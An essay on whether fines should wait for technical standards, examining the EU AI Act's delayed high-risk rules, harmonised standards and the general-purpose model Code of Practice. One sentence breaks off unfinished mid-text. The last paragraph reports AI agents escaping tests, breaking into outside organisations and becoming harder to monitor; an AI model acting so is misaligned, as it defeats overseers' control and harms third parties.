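# Should penalties wait until regulators publish the standards they will enforce?

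## What the question is and the terms it needs

Laws on workplace safety, pollution, privacy and, more recently, artificial intelligence often impose a duty before anyone has finished the technical standard that explains how to meet it. A technical standard is a detailed document showing how a product or process can satisfy a legal requirement. Regulators write some standards, and private standards bodies write many others. When a standard is late, the law can still take effect, which raises the question of whether a company that fails to meet the duty in the meantime should be fined.

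One example is Article 9 of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, which applies to high-risk AI systems such as software for screening job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider of such a system must manage its risks throughout its life, designing them out as far as is technically feasible and controlling the rest, until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The article gives no number for "acceptable" and no method for setting one. It also requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, but gives no figures for these either. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes reading "judged to be acceptable" through older principles of safety law, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable. That would help a company think about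 the problem but would not give it a measurable limit. European standards were supposed to supply the detail, but they ran late, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duty.

### Three dates

An invented company of forty people sells software that ranks job applicants. Its own tests show that the software passes over qualified applicants older than 55 somewhat more often than younger ones, and a new law requires the company to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. The duty date is the day this requirement starts to apply. The standard date is the day a standards body or regulator publishes the document explaining how to meet it. The penalty date is the first day a regulator can fine a breach. The penalty date cannot sensibly come before the duty date, since until then there is no breach to fine, but the standard date can fall before, between or after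 the other two.

| Arrangement | Standard date | Duty date | Penalty date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard first | January 2029 | January 2030 | January 2030 |
| Fines before the standard | January 2031 | January 2030 | January 2030 |
| Fines wait | January 2031 | January 2030 | July 2031 |
| Duty waits | January 2031 | January 2032 | January 2032 |

Publishing the standard first causes little trouble, because the company has a year to read it, learn, say, that the gap between age groups must stay under two percentage points, and rebuild the software.

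If fines start before the standard is published, the company spends 2030 guessing what the limit will be. It might settle on a gap of four points, and a regulator might then fine it for that. If no fine comes and the standard appears in 2031 with a limit of two points, the company pays for the same work twice.

If only the fines wait, the company owes the same duty throughout 2030 and has to make the same guess, but it can't be fined for a wrong guess until six months after the standard comes out. If the duty waits too, then under this law the company may leave the software as it is until 2032.

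The table doesn't show two important drafting choices. A law with a late penalty date has to settle whether the regulator may later fine conduct from the months before that date. If it may, the late date delays fines for that conduct but doesn't prevent them. The law also has to either fix the penalty date on the calendar or count it from the standard's publication. Suppose the penalty date is fixed at July 2031 and the standard slips from January 2031 to 2032. Fines could then begin before the standard is published, though no one chose that. Counting from publication avoids this problem but lets whoever drafts the standard control when fines begin.

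### Which documents bind a company

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. A regulation, in American and British usage, is a binding rule that an agency or minister makes under powers that a statute grants. An EU Regulation with a capital R, such as the AI Act, however, is legislation that the European Parliament and the Council of member states adopt, and is roughly equivalent to a statute.

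Technical standards start out with no legal force. A trade handbook from the American National Standards Institute, ANSI (2022), reproduces the World Trade Organization's definitions, which reserve "standard" for voluntary documents and call mandatory ones "technical regulations". Guidance, a regulator's published interpretation of a law, does not itself bind companies either.

Voluntary documents can still matter a lot in a dispute. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, issues two kinds (HSE, 2024). Companies don't have to follow its ordinary guidance, but those that do will normally be doing enough to comply with the law. Its Approved Codes of Practice have a stronger status, because a company that follows a code has done enough on the matters the code covers. A company may choose another method, but if prosecutors prove that it departed from the code, the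 court will find it at fault unless it shows that it complied with the law in some other way.

The EU's comparable device is the harmonised standard, a European standard that private standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The Commission then cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities take it to meet the legal requirement unless they can show otherwise. The Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes this as shifting the burden of proof onto public authorities. The presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* page.

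So a company without the standard lacks both instructions and a defence. A regulator can supply instructions fairly quickly by issuing guidance, but the defence is harder to replace. The voluntary codes of practice that the Commission promotes for other parts of the AI Act, for instance, do not carry the presumption. The standards bodies had published the first AI Act standard, on quality management, by July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), but a published standard carries the presumption only after the Commission has reviewed it against the Act and cited it. An EU standard can therefore have two plausible "standard dates", publication and citation, and a company that cares mostly about protection will look to the second.

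### Results and methods

How much a company needs the unpublished standard depends on how the law is worded. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) summarised a Harvard workshop of US regulators and researchers on rules that fix a result and leave the method to the company, as opposed to rules that prescribe the method. It also distinguished loosely worded rules from tightly worded ones. For example, a rule could require that plants beside a railway track do not "become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility", or that they stay at least three feet from the track. Both rules fix a result, but the railway can check the second with a tape measure, so nobody would need to write a further standard to explain it.

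A duty to keep risk "acceptable" defines the required result loosely, and most disputes about whether penalties should wait for published standards concern duties of this type. Loose wording lets firms look for the cheapest method and keeps the rule from becoming outdated when technology changes. But the workshop participants pointed out that searching for a method costs money, which falls hardest on small firms, and that some firms would rather be told what to do. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre in Virginia, observes that a company that implements a prescribed design can be confident that it complies.

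The UK government paper *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation* found that regulators rarely use either approach in its pure form, and that non-binding guidelines and safe harbours often accompany broad goals. A safe harbour is a rule that protects anyone who follows a named framework or practice from some or all liability.

Other devices affect when duties or penalties apply. A grace period is a stated time during which a duty applies but regulators do not fine breaches, or during which existing products need not yet comply. Enforcement discretion is a regulator's choice not to pursue some breaches for a time, even though the law applies. A cure period is a fixed time to correct a breach after notice, before any penalty.

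These devices give companies different degrees of security. A legislature usually writes a grace period into the law, and a regulator cannot shorten it. Regulators often announce enforcement discretion in what American lawyers call a policy statement, which the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) describes as advice to the public on how an agency proposes to use a discretionary power. A company relying on one has only a statement of the regulator's intentions, because the law has not changed. The labels can also mislead. The EU's amending Regulation uses "grace period" for high-risk systems already on sale, whose providers may keep selling the same model for as long as its design stays unchanged. Because this permission has no end date, it works more like grandfathering, which exempts products already on the market from a new rule.

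### The case for waiting

The oldest argument for waiting is fair notice, the principle that a state may punish only those who had a reasonable chance to know what the law required. In Executive Order 13892 (2019), President Trump barred US agencies from bringing civil enforcement actions without first giving public notice of the legal standards that apply. The order also required agencies to avoid "unfair surprise", which it defines as a lack of "reasonable certainty or fair warning" about what a standard requires.

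The order supports waiting less than it might appear to. Trump presented its safeguards as going beyond those that courts had found in the Constitution, so it is a statement of policy, not of what courts require before a fine. He also did not require agencies to wait for technical standards. They could still prove a violation from the statute or regulation alone, but they could not treat a departure from mere guidance as a violation. The dispute is then about whether a word like "acceptable", standing alone in a statute, gives fair warning. The answer may differ between a large manufacturer with a safety department and our company of forty.

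Vague words also make arbitrary enforcement easier. One inspector may tolerate a four-point gap between age groups while another fines a company for a three-point gap, and an inspector who dislikes a company can nearly always find something unacceptable about its product. The EU faces this problem on a large scale because national authorities enforce most of the AI Act. The Act's 2026 amendment cites "divergent interpretation and uneven application" across member states as a reason to have standards and guidance ready in time.

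Hindsight is a related worry. After an accident, the risk a company accepted beforehand looks unacceptable to nearly everyone, including the people deciding on the fine. A standard sets the test for acceptable risk before anything has gone wrong. This argument is strongest for rare disasters, where, as Coglianese and colleagues reported, nobody can observe performance directly, so firms and regulators have to rely on predictions.

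A company that guesses what a standard will require may also have to pay to rebuild when the standard comes out, and EU legislators cited a "significant increase in implementation costs" as a reason for postponing. It is less clear how much of its early spending a company would lose, because it would need to list its risks, test for them and keep records under almost any version of the standard. Most of the waste is probably in the details, such as a testing tool that measures the wrong quantity, and it grows the further the final standard departs from existing good practice.

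### The case against waiting

Opponents of waiting point out that the duty is already law. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, two years before its high-risk rules were originally due to apply, and any provider could read Article 9 in the meantime. If fines have to wait for a standard, an unelected drafting committee can delay enforcement of part of an act of parliament by working slowly.

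Legislators are also quite willing to enforce open wording when they think the harm is bad enough. The same EU Regulation that postponed the high-risk duties added a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for that purpose. It also covers systems for which such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards in place. Adequacy depends on the state of the art and on whether the safeguards demonstrably work in the particular case. That is not obviously clearer than "acceptable". (The amendment does list examples of safeguards, such as filtering and refusal training, which helps a little.)

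Some breaches can be identified without a published standard. Article 9 requires a provider to establish, document and maintain a risk management system, and a provider that has none is in breach however the article is read. The missing standard matters for companies whose compliance is unclear. A defender of waiting can answer that regulators would then have to separate the flagrant cases from the doubtful ones, which is the discretion that companies fear. A partial delay may reduce some of this problem. The EU's data protection authorities, EDPB and EDPS (2026), expressed concern about postponing the high-risk rules and invited legislators to consider keeping the original timetable for certain obligations, such as transparency, and limiting the length of other delays.

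The strongest objection to my mind would be

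## The EU postpones its high-risk AI rules because standards are late

An AI system can count as high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Annex I lists existing product-safety laws, and covers AI systems that are safety components of products, such as medical devices, that need an outside assessment before sale. Our forty-person company's software for ranking job applicants falls under Annex III.

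Both kinds of provider must meet the same requirements. Articles 9 to 15 cover risk management, training data, technical documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Article 17 adds a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the company's products. Much of the wording is as open to interpretation as "acceptable" in Article 9. For instance, training data must be "sufficiently representative", and a system must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy.

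Since 1985, EU legislators have deliberately limited product law to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, as the European Commission explained in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Following a harmonised standard is optional. A provider may show in some other way that its data are representative enough, but then it has to make the case itself, without the presumption of conformity, and an authority may reject it.

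### How the standards fell behind

CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission asked them in May 2023, while Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the Act, to deliver the high-risk standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission revised its request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August, which they also missed.

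Flaws in the drafts were part of the trouble. About a dozen officials reviewed every draft in February 2025, and the European Commission told the Ombudsman that they had found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope and the way the standards fitted together. Under the officials' checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. A company worried about fines would want something close to this, but such a standard is much harder to write than a statement of good intentions.

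The Commission considered whether an existing international standard for managing AI inside organisations, ISO/IEC 42001, could cover Article 17. It decided against this because the standard uses a different idea of risk and has a different overall aim.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures to speed up the standards (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in its public enquiry, when national members and outsiders comment, the bodies could skip the final formal vote. The boards aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

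When the standards bodies skip the vote, they will deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard, which the committee is to start immediately after publishing the first. A company that builds its procedures around the first version may therefore have to revise them fairly soon, which weakens the idea that a published standard settles what the law requires.

So far one standard has come through. EN 18286, on quality management, went out for public enquiry from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, as Adam Leon Smith reported in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) puts its adoption at 12 July 2026 and the citation in the Official Journal at 14 October. (The Parliament's research service dates its publication to October, which matches the citation.)

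The ranking company can use EN 18286, which supports Article 17, to organise responsibilities, documents and checks over the life of its software. The standard does not set a limit on the gap between age groups that the company may tolerate, which falls under the articles on risk, data and accuracy. On 21 October 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service still listed all the other standards as under development. CEN and CENELEC had hoped to have them ready by the fourth quarter of 2026.

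The first standard took just under a year to go from the opening of its enquiry to citation in the Official Journal, including about three months between adoption and citation. If later standards take as long, any draft whose enquiry opens after mid-December 2026 will be cited too late for 2 December 2027, when the rules for Annex III systems now start to apply. One case is thin evidence, and the emergency measures may speed up the process, but the sixteen-month postponement still leaves less time than its length suggests.

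The Commission did not have to depend entirely on the committee, because Article 41 of the Act lets it adopt its own technical rules, called "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity. It told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any at that stage because it valued the industry and social consensus behind standards. It added that it could issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Its reason is respectable, but the Commission still chose not to use its substitute for the missing defence.

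### A floating start date and a fixed one

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, explains that the Commission would first confirm that harmonised standards or other compliance tools were available. The rules would then apply six months later to Annex III systems and twelve months later to Annex I systems. If the confirmation never came, they would apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

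A slow committee could not have delayed the law on its own, because "other tools" would also have been enough. The Commission could in principle have started the countdown by issuing its own guidance.

Parliament and the Council dropped the confirmation step and made the backstops the start dates. Their positions date from 16 and 29 June 2026, and the presidents of the two institutions signed the Regulation on 8 July, according to the Official Journal. (Parliament's research service instead gives 29 May as the date of adoption.) The Regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply to Annex III systems. By then, companies that had prepared for the original date had done most of their spending, which those counting on a delay had been able to put off.

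The table compares the two designs for some invented confirmation dates.

| Commission confirms that tools exist | Proposal: Annex III rules start | Proposal: Annex I rules start | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | 1 August 2027 | 1 February 2028 | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 1 July 2028 | the same |
| Never | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 2 August 2028 (backstop) | the same |

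The floating date could only have brought the rules forward, and for Annex III systems only if the Commission had confirmed the tools before 2 June 2027. Legislators fixed the dates instead, which removed the chance of an earlier start but gave companies a date they could plan around.

According to Recital 40 of the Regulation (recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the binding articles), legislators postponed the rules because standards, common specifications and alternative guidance were late, and because countries were late in setting up the national authorities that are supposed to supervise the rules. Legislators thought that together these delays endangered the start of the rules and could raise costs by more than keeping the old date was worth. Late standards were only part of the problem, because even with a full set of standards in August 2026, some countries would have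 had nobody ready to enforce the rules.

The recital doesn't explicitly explain why the floating date was dropped, but it refers to ensuring "legal certainty" and avoiding "further delays", and a fixed date suits both aims. Under the proposal, an Annex III provider might have had only six months' notice, and companies could have argued about whether one standard out of many, or a set of guidelines, was enough to start that period. The Commission would also have been judging whether its own preparations were adequate, and the rules would have started later if it decided they weren't.

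As in the previous section's example, a fixed date takes no account of whether the standard has arrived. Legislators responded with a recital saying that the Commission "should ensure" that support measures are in place in due time, but it has no sanction attached. They also set a few deadlines in the articles. For example, the Commission must publish guidelines on combining the Act with product-safety law by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring products after sale by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules start. If the main standards slip again, the EU will have to choose between applying open-ended duties without them and postponing a second time.

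Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the new Regulation for a different reason. She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Regulation is mostly cosmetic and has only "bought (itself) more time". On that view, publishing the standards would not solve the problem.

### The duty moved along with the fines

The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems and the obligations of the companies that make and use them. Until December 2027, the ranking company has no duty under the AI Act to manage the risks of its software or keep the required documentation, so it can't breach those sections and authorities can't order it to correct anything under them. Data protection and discrimination law still apply. The duty date and the penalty date moved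 together, whereas for general-purpose AI models the EU let the duties begin a year before the fines.

Pausing only the fines would probably not have been enough for some Annex I products. These products need a certificate from an outside assessor before anyone may sell them, and European Union legislators noted that countries were late in setting up their assessment frameworks. If the duty had taken effect with no assessor available, manufacturers could not have lawfully sold these products, even with fines paused.

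Annex III is different because the Regulation currently provides outside assessors only for its biometric systems. A provider of hiring software checks its own compliance, so the EU could have let the duty to comply begin in August 2026 and held back the fines until the standards were ready. The provider would have had to list its risks, run tests and keep records during the sixteen months of the postponement, with some protection against being punished for guessing the standards wrong. I have not found a reason in the recitals for rejecting this option. The shortage of national authorities is a possible reason, but it is more an argument against expecting enforcement than against imposing the duty.

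### A lasting exemption for products already on sale

Postponing the high-risk rules also widened the largely open-ended exemption for systems already on sale. Under Article 111(2) of the Act, the rules apply to a system that was on the market before their start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so the delay extends the exemption to systems that go on sale before the new date.

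Under Recital 39, a given type and model is "on the market" from the date the provider sold its first unit. If that sale was lawful and came before the cut-off, later units need no new certificate.

Suppose the ranking company first sells version 1 of its software on 1 October 2026. Under the original timetable, the rules would have taken effect two months earlier, and version 1 would have had to comply from its first sale. Under the new timetable, version 1 is exempt because it goes on the market fourteen months before the cut-off. The company can sell it to new customers in 2028 and 2031 without ever writing a risk management plan. A rival that launches a nearly identical product on 15 January 2028 must comply in full from the first day.

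If the first company rebuilds its software in March 2029 to score video interviews as well as CVs, that is presumably a significant change of design, so the new version must meet all the requirements. If the company makes its product for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it has changed nothing.

This gives companies an odd incentive to put a product on sale before December 2027, even in a fairly rough state, and then to leave its design alone so that it stays exempt. The company in our example knows that its software passes over older applicants somewhat too often. Retraining the software to fix this might count as a significant change and trigger every high-risk duty at once, while leaving it as it is would have no consequences under the Act.

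The practical effect depends on how authorities interpret "significant". Recital 39 first describes the exemption as lasting while the design "remains unchanged", but then describes it as ending with a "significant change". The binding article uses "significant", so small fixes should not end the exemption. Most commercial software changes a lot within a few years, so I would guess that many exemptions will lapse fairly quickly. They will probably last longest for AI inside physical products that manufacturers sell unaltered for a decade. Still, the postponement lets an additional sixteen months of new Annex III products and twelve months of new Annex I products qualify.

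### Who wanted the delay

Business groups mostly welcomed the postponement but disagreed about its form. Niestadt reports that CCIA Europe, a trade association for computer and communications companies, asked for and got fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA wanted the rules to start one year after the harmonised standards were in place.

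SMEunited, which represents small businesses, also wanted the start date tied to the standards, and to official guidance as well. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, supported aligning the deadlines with the standards. The European Digital SME Alliance called the package "a step forward" but was more interested in getting public bodies to buy European technology.

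The split makes some sense, because a large company with its own lawyers can make its own case that it complies if it has to, and it most needs a date for its budget. A firm of forty people is more likely to be stuck without the standard, so a fixed date that arrives before the standard would hurt it more. But when the Commission asked for evidence in autumn 2025, small and medium-sized companies asked for support tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law, while business representatives more generally called for a new timetable.

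Consumer and civil society organisations opposed the delay. Shortly before the proposal came out, a group of them joined trade unions in urging the Commission to stop any attempt to reopen the AI Act and the EU's other digital laws. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected to the postponement and to several other parts of the package.

The EU's data protection authorities took a middle position in Joint Opinion 1/2026, delivered on 20 January 2026. They supported the general aim of easing the Act's problems but worried about postponing the high-risk rules and suggested keeping the old date for some of them. They also opposed a plan to stop registering systems that their providers had judged not to be high-risk. Legislators listened on registration, which survives with fewer details to fill in, but they postponed all the requirements for high-risk systems.

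The evidence behind the decision was slight. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It estimated that all the AI Act changes together would save up to €429.5 million a year, a total it reaches only by using the top of the timetable range. Including the postponement in an annual figure is also odd, because a delay saves money only while it lasts, and businesses will still have to pay some of the cost later.

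The Commission carried out no separate impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were "technical in nature". Niestadt notes that not all stakeholders agreed. The Commission's own rules call for an assessment when a proposal is likely to have a major impact or when there is a choice between policy options. It clearly had a choice here, since it could have proposed fixed dates, a pause on fines or common specifications. An assessment would also have had to consider how many job applicants or benefit claimants would face untested systems in the meantime, and how many systems would keep the exemption permanently. Without one, the EU had an estimate of what companies would save but no comparable estimate of what anyone else would lose.

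### Who writes the standards

Companies help to write the standards and may benefit from a delay, so it is reasonable to ask whether the delay was an accident. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominated JTC 21. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes, and to make consultants name their clients.

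The European Commission answered that industry's role was inevitably central because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the committee's experts. Small Business Standards, an EU-funded body that represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management and quality management standards, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness.

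That majority is hard to interpret. The Commission has no official statistics on the committee's membership. The committee's online document platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct bars participants from revealing one another's affiliations without consent. An "independent" may be a consultant with no stake in the outcome or one with a large technology company as a client. A head count also doesn't measure who has the time to draft text. The Commission acknowledges that the cost and length of the process make it difficult for the civil society bodies to take part.

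Providers have reasons to want both delay and timely standards. Delay spares them duties, and each month before the start date lets more products into the exemption. But providers also want the presumption of conformity that comes with following the standards, and once a start date is certain, a late standard leaves them without that presumption when their duties begin. Under the Commission's proposal, the rules could not have started before the backstop date unless the compliance tools were ready, so providers could have gained from slow work on standards until then. The fixed date removed that incentive, at least for those who believe the EU will not postpone again. Others can still hope that missing standards will lead to another extension, as they did this time.

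I know of no evidence that anyone slowed the work down on purpose, and the delay has ordinary explanations. The committee began before the Act was final, the first drafts fell short of the Commission's checklist, and a large group had to reach consensus on questions with no settled practice. The emergency measures of October 2025 also suggest that the organisations involved wanted to finish. Still, outsiders can't really check this because affiliations are hidden.

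The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. It concluded that the Commission properly reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) raises a more basic objection, that the EU should not use standards at all to define ethical values or fundamental rights. How large an age gap to tolerate in hiring software is at least partly such a question. If BEUC is right, legislators should set that limit themselves rather than wait for the committee, even if it would meet every deadline.

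### Reading the standard

Fair notice also depends on whether companies can read the standards. Standards bodies hold the copyright and normally sell their standards, even those that support EU law. *Making digital regulation work*, a 2025 paper on the standards for the AI Act, lists "unjustifiable costs" among the problems with the process.

Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, sued the Commission for refusing to give them copies of certain harmonised standards. On 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice overturned the refusal. It held that these standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest therefore justified disclosing them. Fortuna (2024) reported in Euronews that the ruling could curb a lucrative business for the standards bodies. This could add to delays, because bodies that earn less from selling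 standards may have less to spend on writing them, unless public money makes up the difference.

The European Commission infers that the ruling doesn't cover drafts, minutes or finished standards awaiting citation, because a standard has no legal effect until it is cited. On this reading, EN 18286 was still an ordinary copyrighted document between July and October 2026, although CEN and CENELEC had already finished it. Anyone can now request it from the Commission.

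Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, was less sure about the drafting papers. In a letter to the Commission's president, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she pointed out that the Court had not ruled on whether the public interest might also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

The company of forty can therefore read the most useful document, the draft on risk management, only during the public enquiry, when anyone may read and comment on it. CEN and CENELEC have a policy of keeping working documents within the bodies that take part in the work. A large company with an engineer on the committee can follow the text as it changes and start adapting its products a year or more before the citation.

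## EU duties on general-purpose AI models, with fines starting a year later

The EU's duties on general-purpose AI models began on time and the fines came later, an arrangement it chose not to use for hiring software. These are the models behind products such as ChatGPT. They can perform many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own software. The Commission's guidelines use a threshold of 10²³ arithmetic operations in training as a rough test of which models count, PPC Land reported.

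Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The most advanced models may pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm, for example by helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Their providers must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. If our forty-person company builds its ranking software on someone else's model, it normally won't have these duties, but it can expect to receive the model's documentation.

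| Model first sold in the EU | Duties start | Commission can fine from |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2025 to 1 August 2026 | On release | 2 August 2026 |
| From 2 August 2026 | On release | On release |

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of it.

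The EU delayed investigative powers as well as fines. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that requests for information and access to models would become mandatory only in August 2026, as Pisonero Hernández reported for the news service Agence Europe. Until then, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could ask companies for information but not require them to provide it. That comes close to an enforcement holiday, a period in which a law is in force but breaking it has no consequence. The EU could have given the office its investigative powers in 2025 and delayed only the fines. The office would then have learned earlier which duties companies were neglecting and which they found hard to interpret.

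### A code in place of a standard

According to the think tank interface, the Act's drafters kept the duties broad so that they would not go out of date, and left the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties began, and on 18 July published guidelines on who the duties cover.

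The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. Companies that sign and follow it should have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other means, but signing does not give them the presumption of conformity. The European Parliamentary Research Service noted that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, 41 months passed between the Commission's request and the first citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, a request in January 2027 would lead to a first citation in mid-2030.

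The missing presumption may matter less in practice here than it does for hiring software. The Commission endorsed the Code and is the only body that can fine these providers, so it would be awkward for it to punish a company for following the Code faithfully. The Act also requires the Commission to take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine. But a court would not have to accept the Commission's view that the Code is adequate.

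Whether fines waited for the standard therefore depends on whether the Code counts as one. If it does, companies had it three weeks before the duties began and almost thirteen months before the Commission could impose fines. If only a harmonised standard counts, the Commission gained the power to fine without one, and nobody has set a date for one.

The Code also needs explaining. On 28 October 2026, nearly three months after fines became possible, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on a single commitment. The commitment requires providers to decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who gives assurance about it. The report analyses the wording, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a checklist. A provider that had already divided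 up these roles in good faith could find that its arrangement doesn't match the checklist. Still, the underlying duty is clear enough that a company that had put nobody in charge of risk could hardly blame the lack of a checklist.

### The promise to signatories

The European Commission offered some leniency for the first year to companies that signed the Code. According to its questions and answers on the Code, if signatories did not carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". In its more cautious general FAQ, the Commission says the AI Office "will not necessarily" consider that such companies have broken their commitments, and gives cybersecurity measures as an example of something that may take time.

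The Commission could not fine anyone during that year, so signatories and non-signatories were equally safe from fines at the time. The promise was worth much more if the Commission could later punish what companies did in those twelve months. The Commission has not made clear whether it can. It has said that it will enforce the duties, "including with fines", from 2 August 2026, which could mean that it will fine only breaches from that date on, or that it can then also fine earlier ones.

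If a provider released a model in October 2025 without a training summary and still had none in September 2026, the Commission can fine it without applying penalties retroactively, because the breach continued after fines became available. But the size of a fine depends partly on how long the breach lasted, so the provider and the Commission might disagree about whether to count all eleven months or only the month since fines became available.

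It is less clear whether the Commission can fine breaches that ended before August 2026. The Commission could argue that the duty already applied and that everyone knew from the Act when fines would start. The provider could reply that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the offence took place, and that no fine applied then. The provider's argument looks stronger, at least if a court treats fines of this size as punishment, but nobody has tested it in court. Legislators could have settled the question with one sentence in the Act.

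### What companies did before fines were possible

Most of the relevant providers signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. In August 2025 the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The lawyer Khayat recorded that Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign. Meta still had the same legal duties, but it would have to demonstrate compliance in its own way.

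The Commission also says that providers sent it information and that its staff held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about assessing and reducing risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler calls the supervision during that period very cooperative. He represents providers, so he saw it first-hand, but from their side.

Compliance was worse on the training summaries. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (26 August 2026) reported that many developers had published only sketchy information about their training data or none at all. This counts against the view that companies mainly need clear instructions, because the Commission had published a form for the summary. How much detail is "sufficient" may be arguable, but that doesn't explain publishing nothing. Part of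 the gap could be lawful, since models sold before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, but the lack of fines probably explains some of it.

### The first requests for information

Virkkunen told Euractiv in the same article that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August, the Monday of that week. (News coverage continued into September, including Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), which may explain why some accounts give a later date.)

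The requests covered safety and copyright. On safety, the Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders and how they monitor use after release. On copyright, it wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published the training-data form or had ignored informal questions. Virkkunen said that some providers received no request in August because the Commission had already been talking closely with them during the year before fines began.

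A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine if it still doesn't reply. The Commission can also fine a company for a false, incomplete or misleading answer (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It can test a model, order the provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall the model. But the AI Office describes dialogue as its "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue falls short.

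In October, the EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into outside organisations. It had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, and it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

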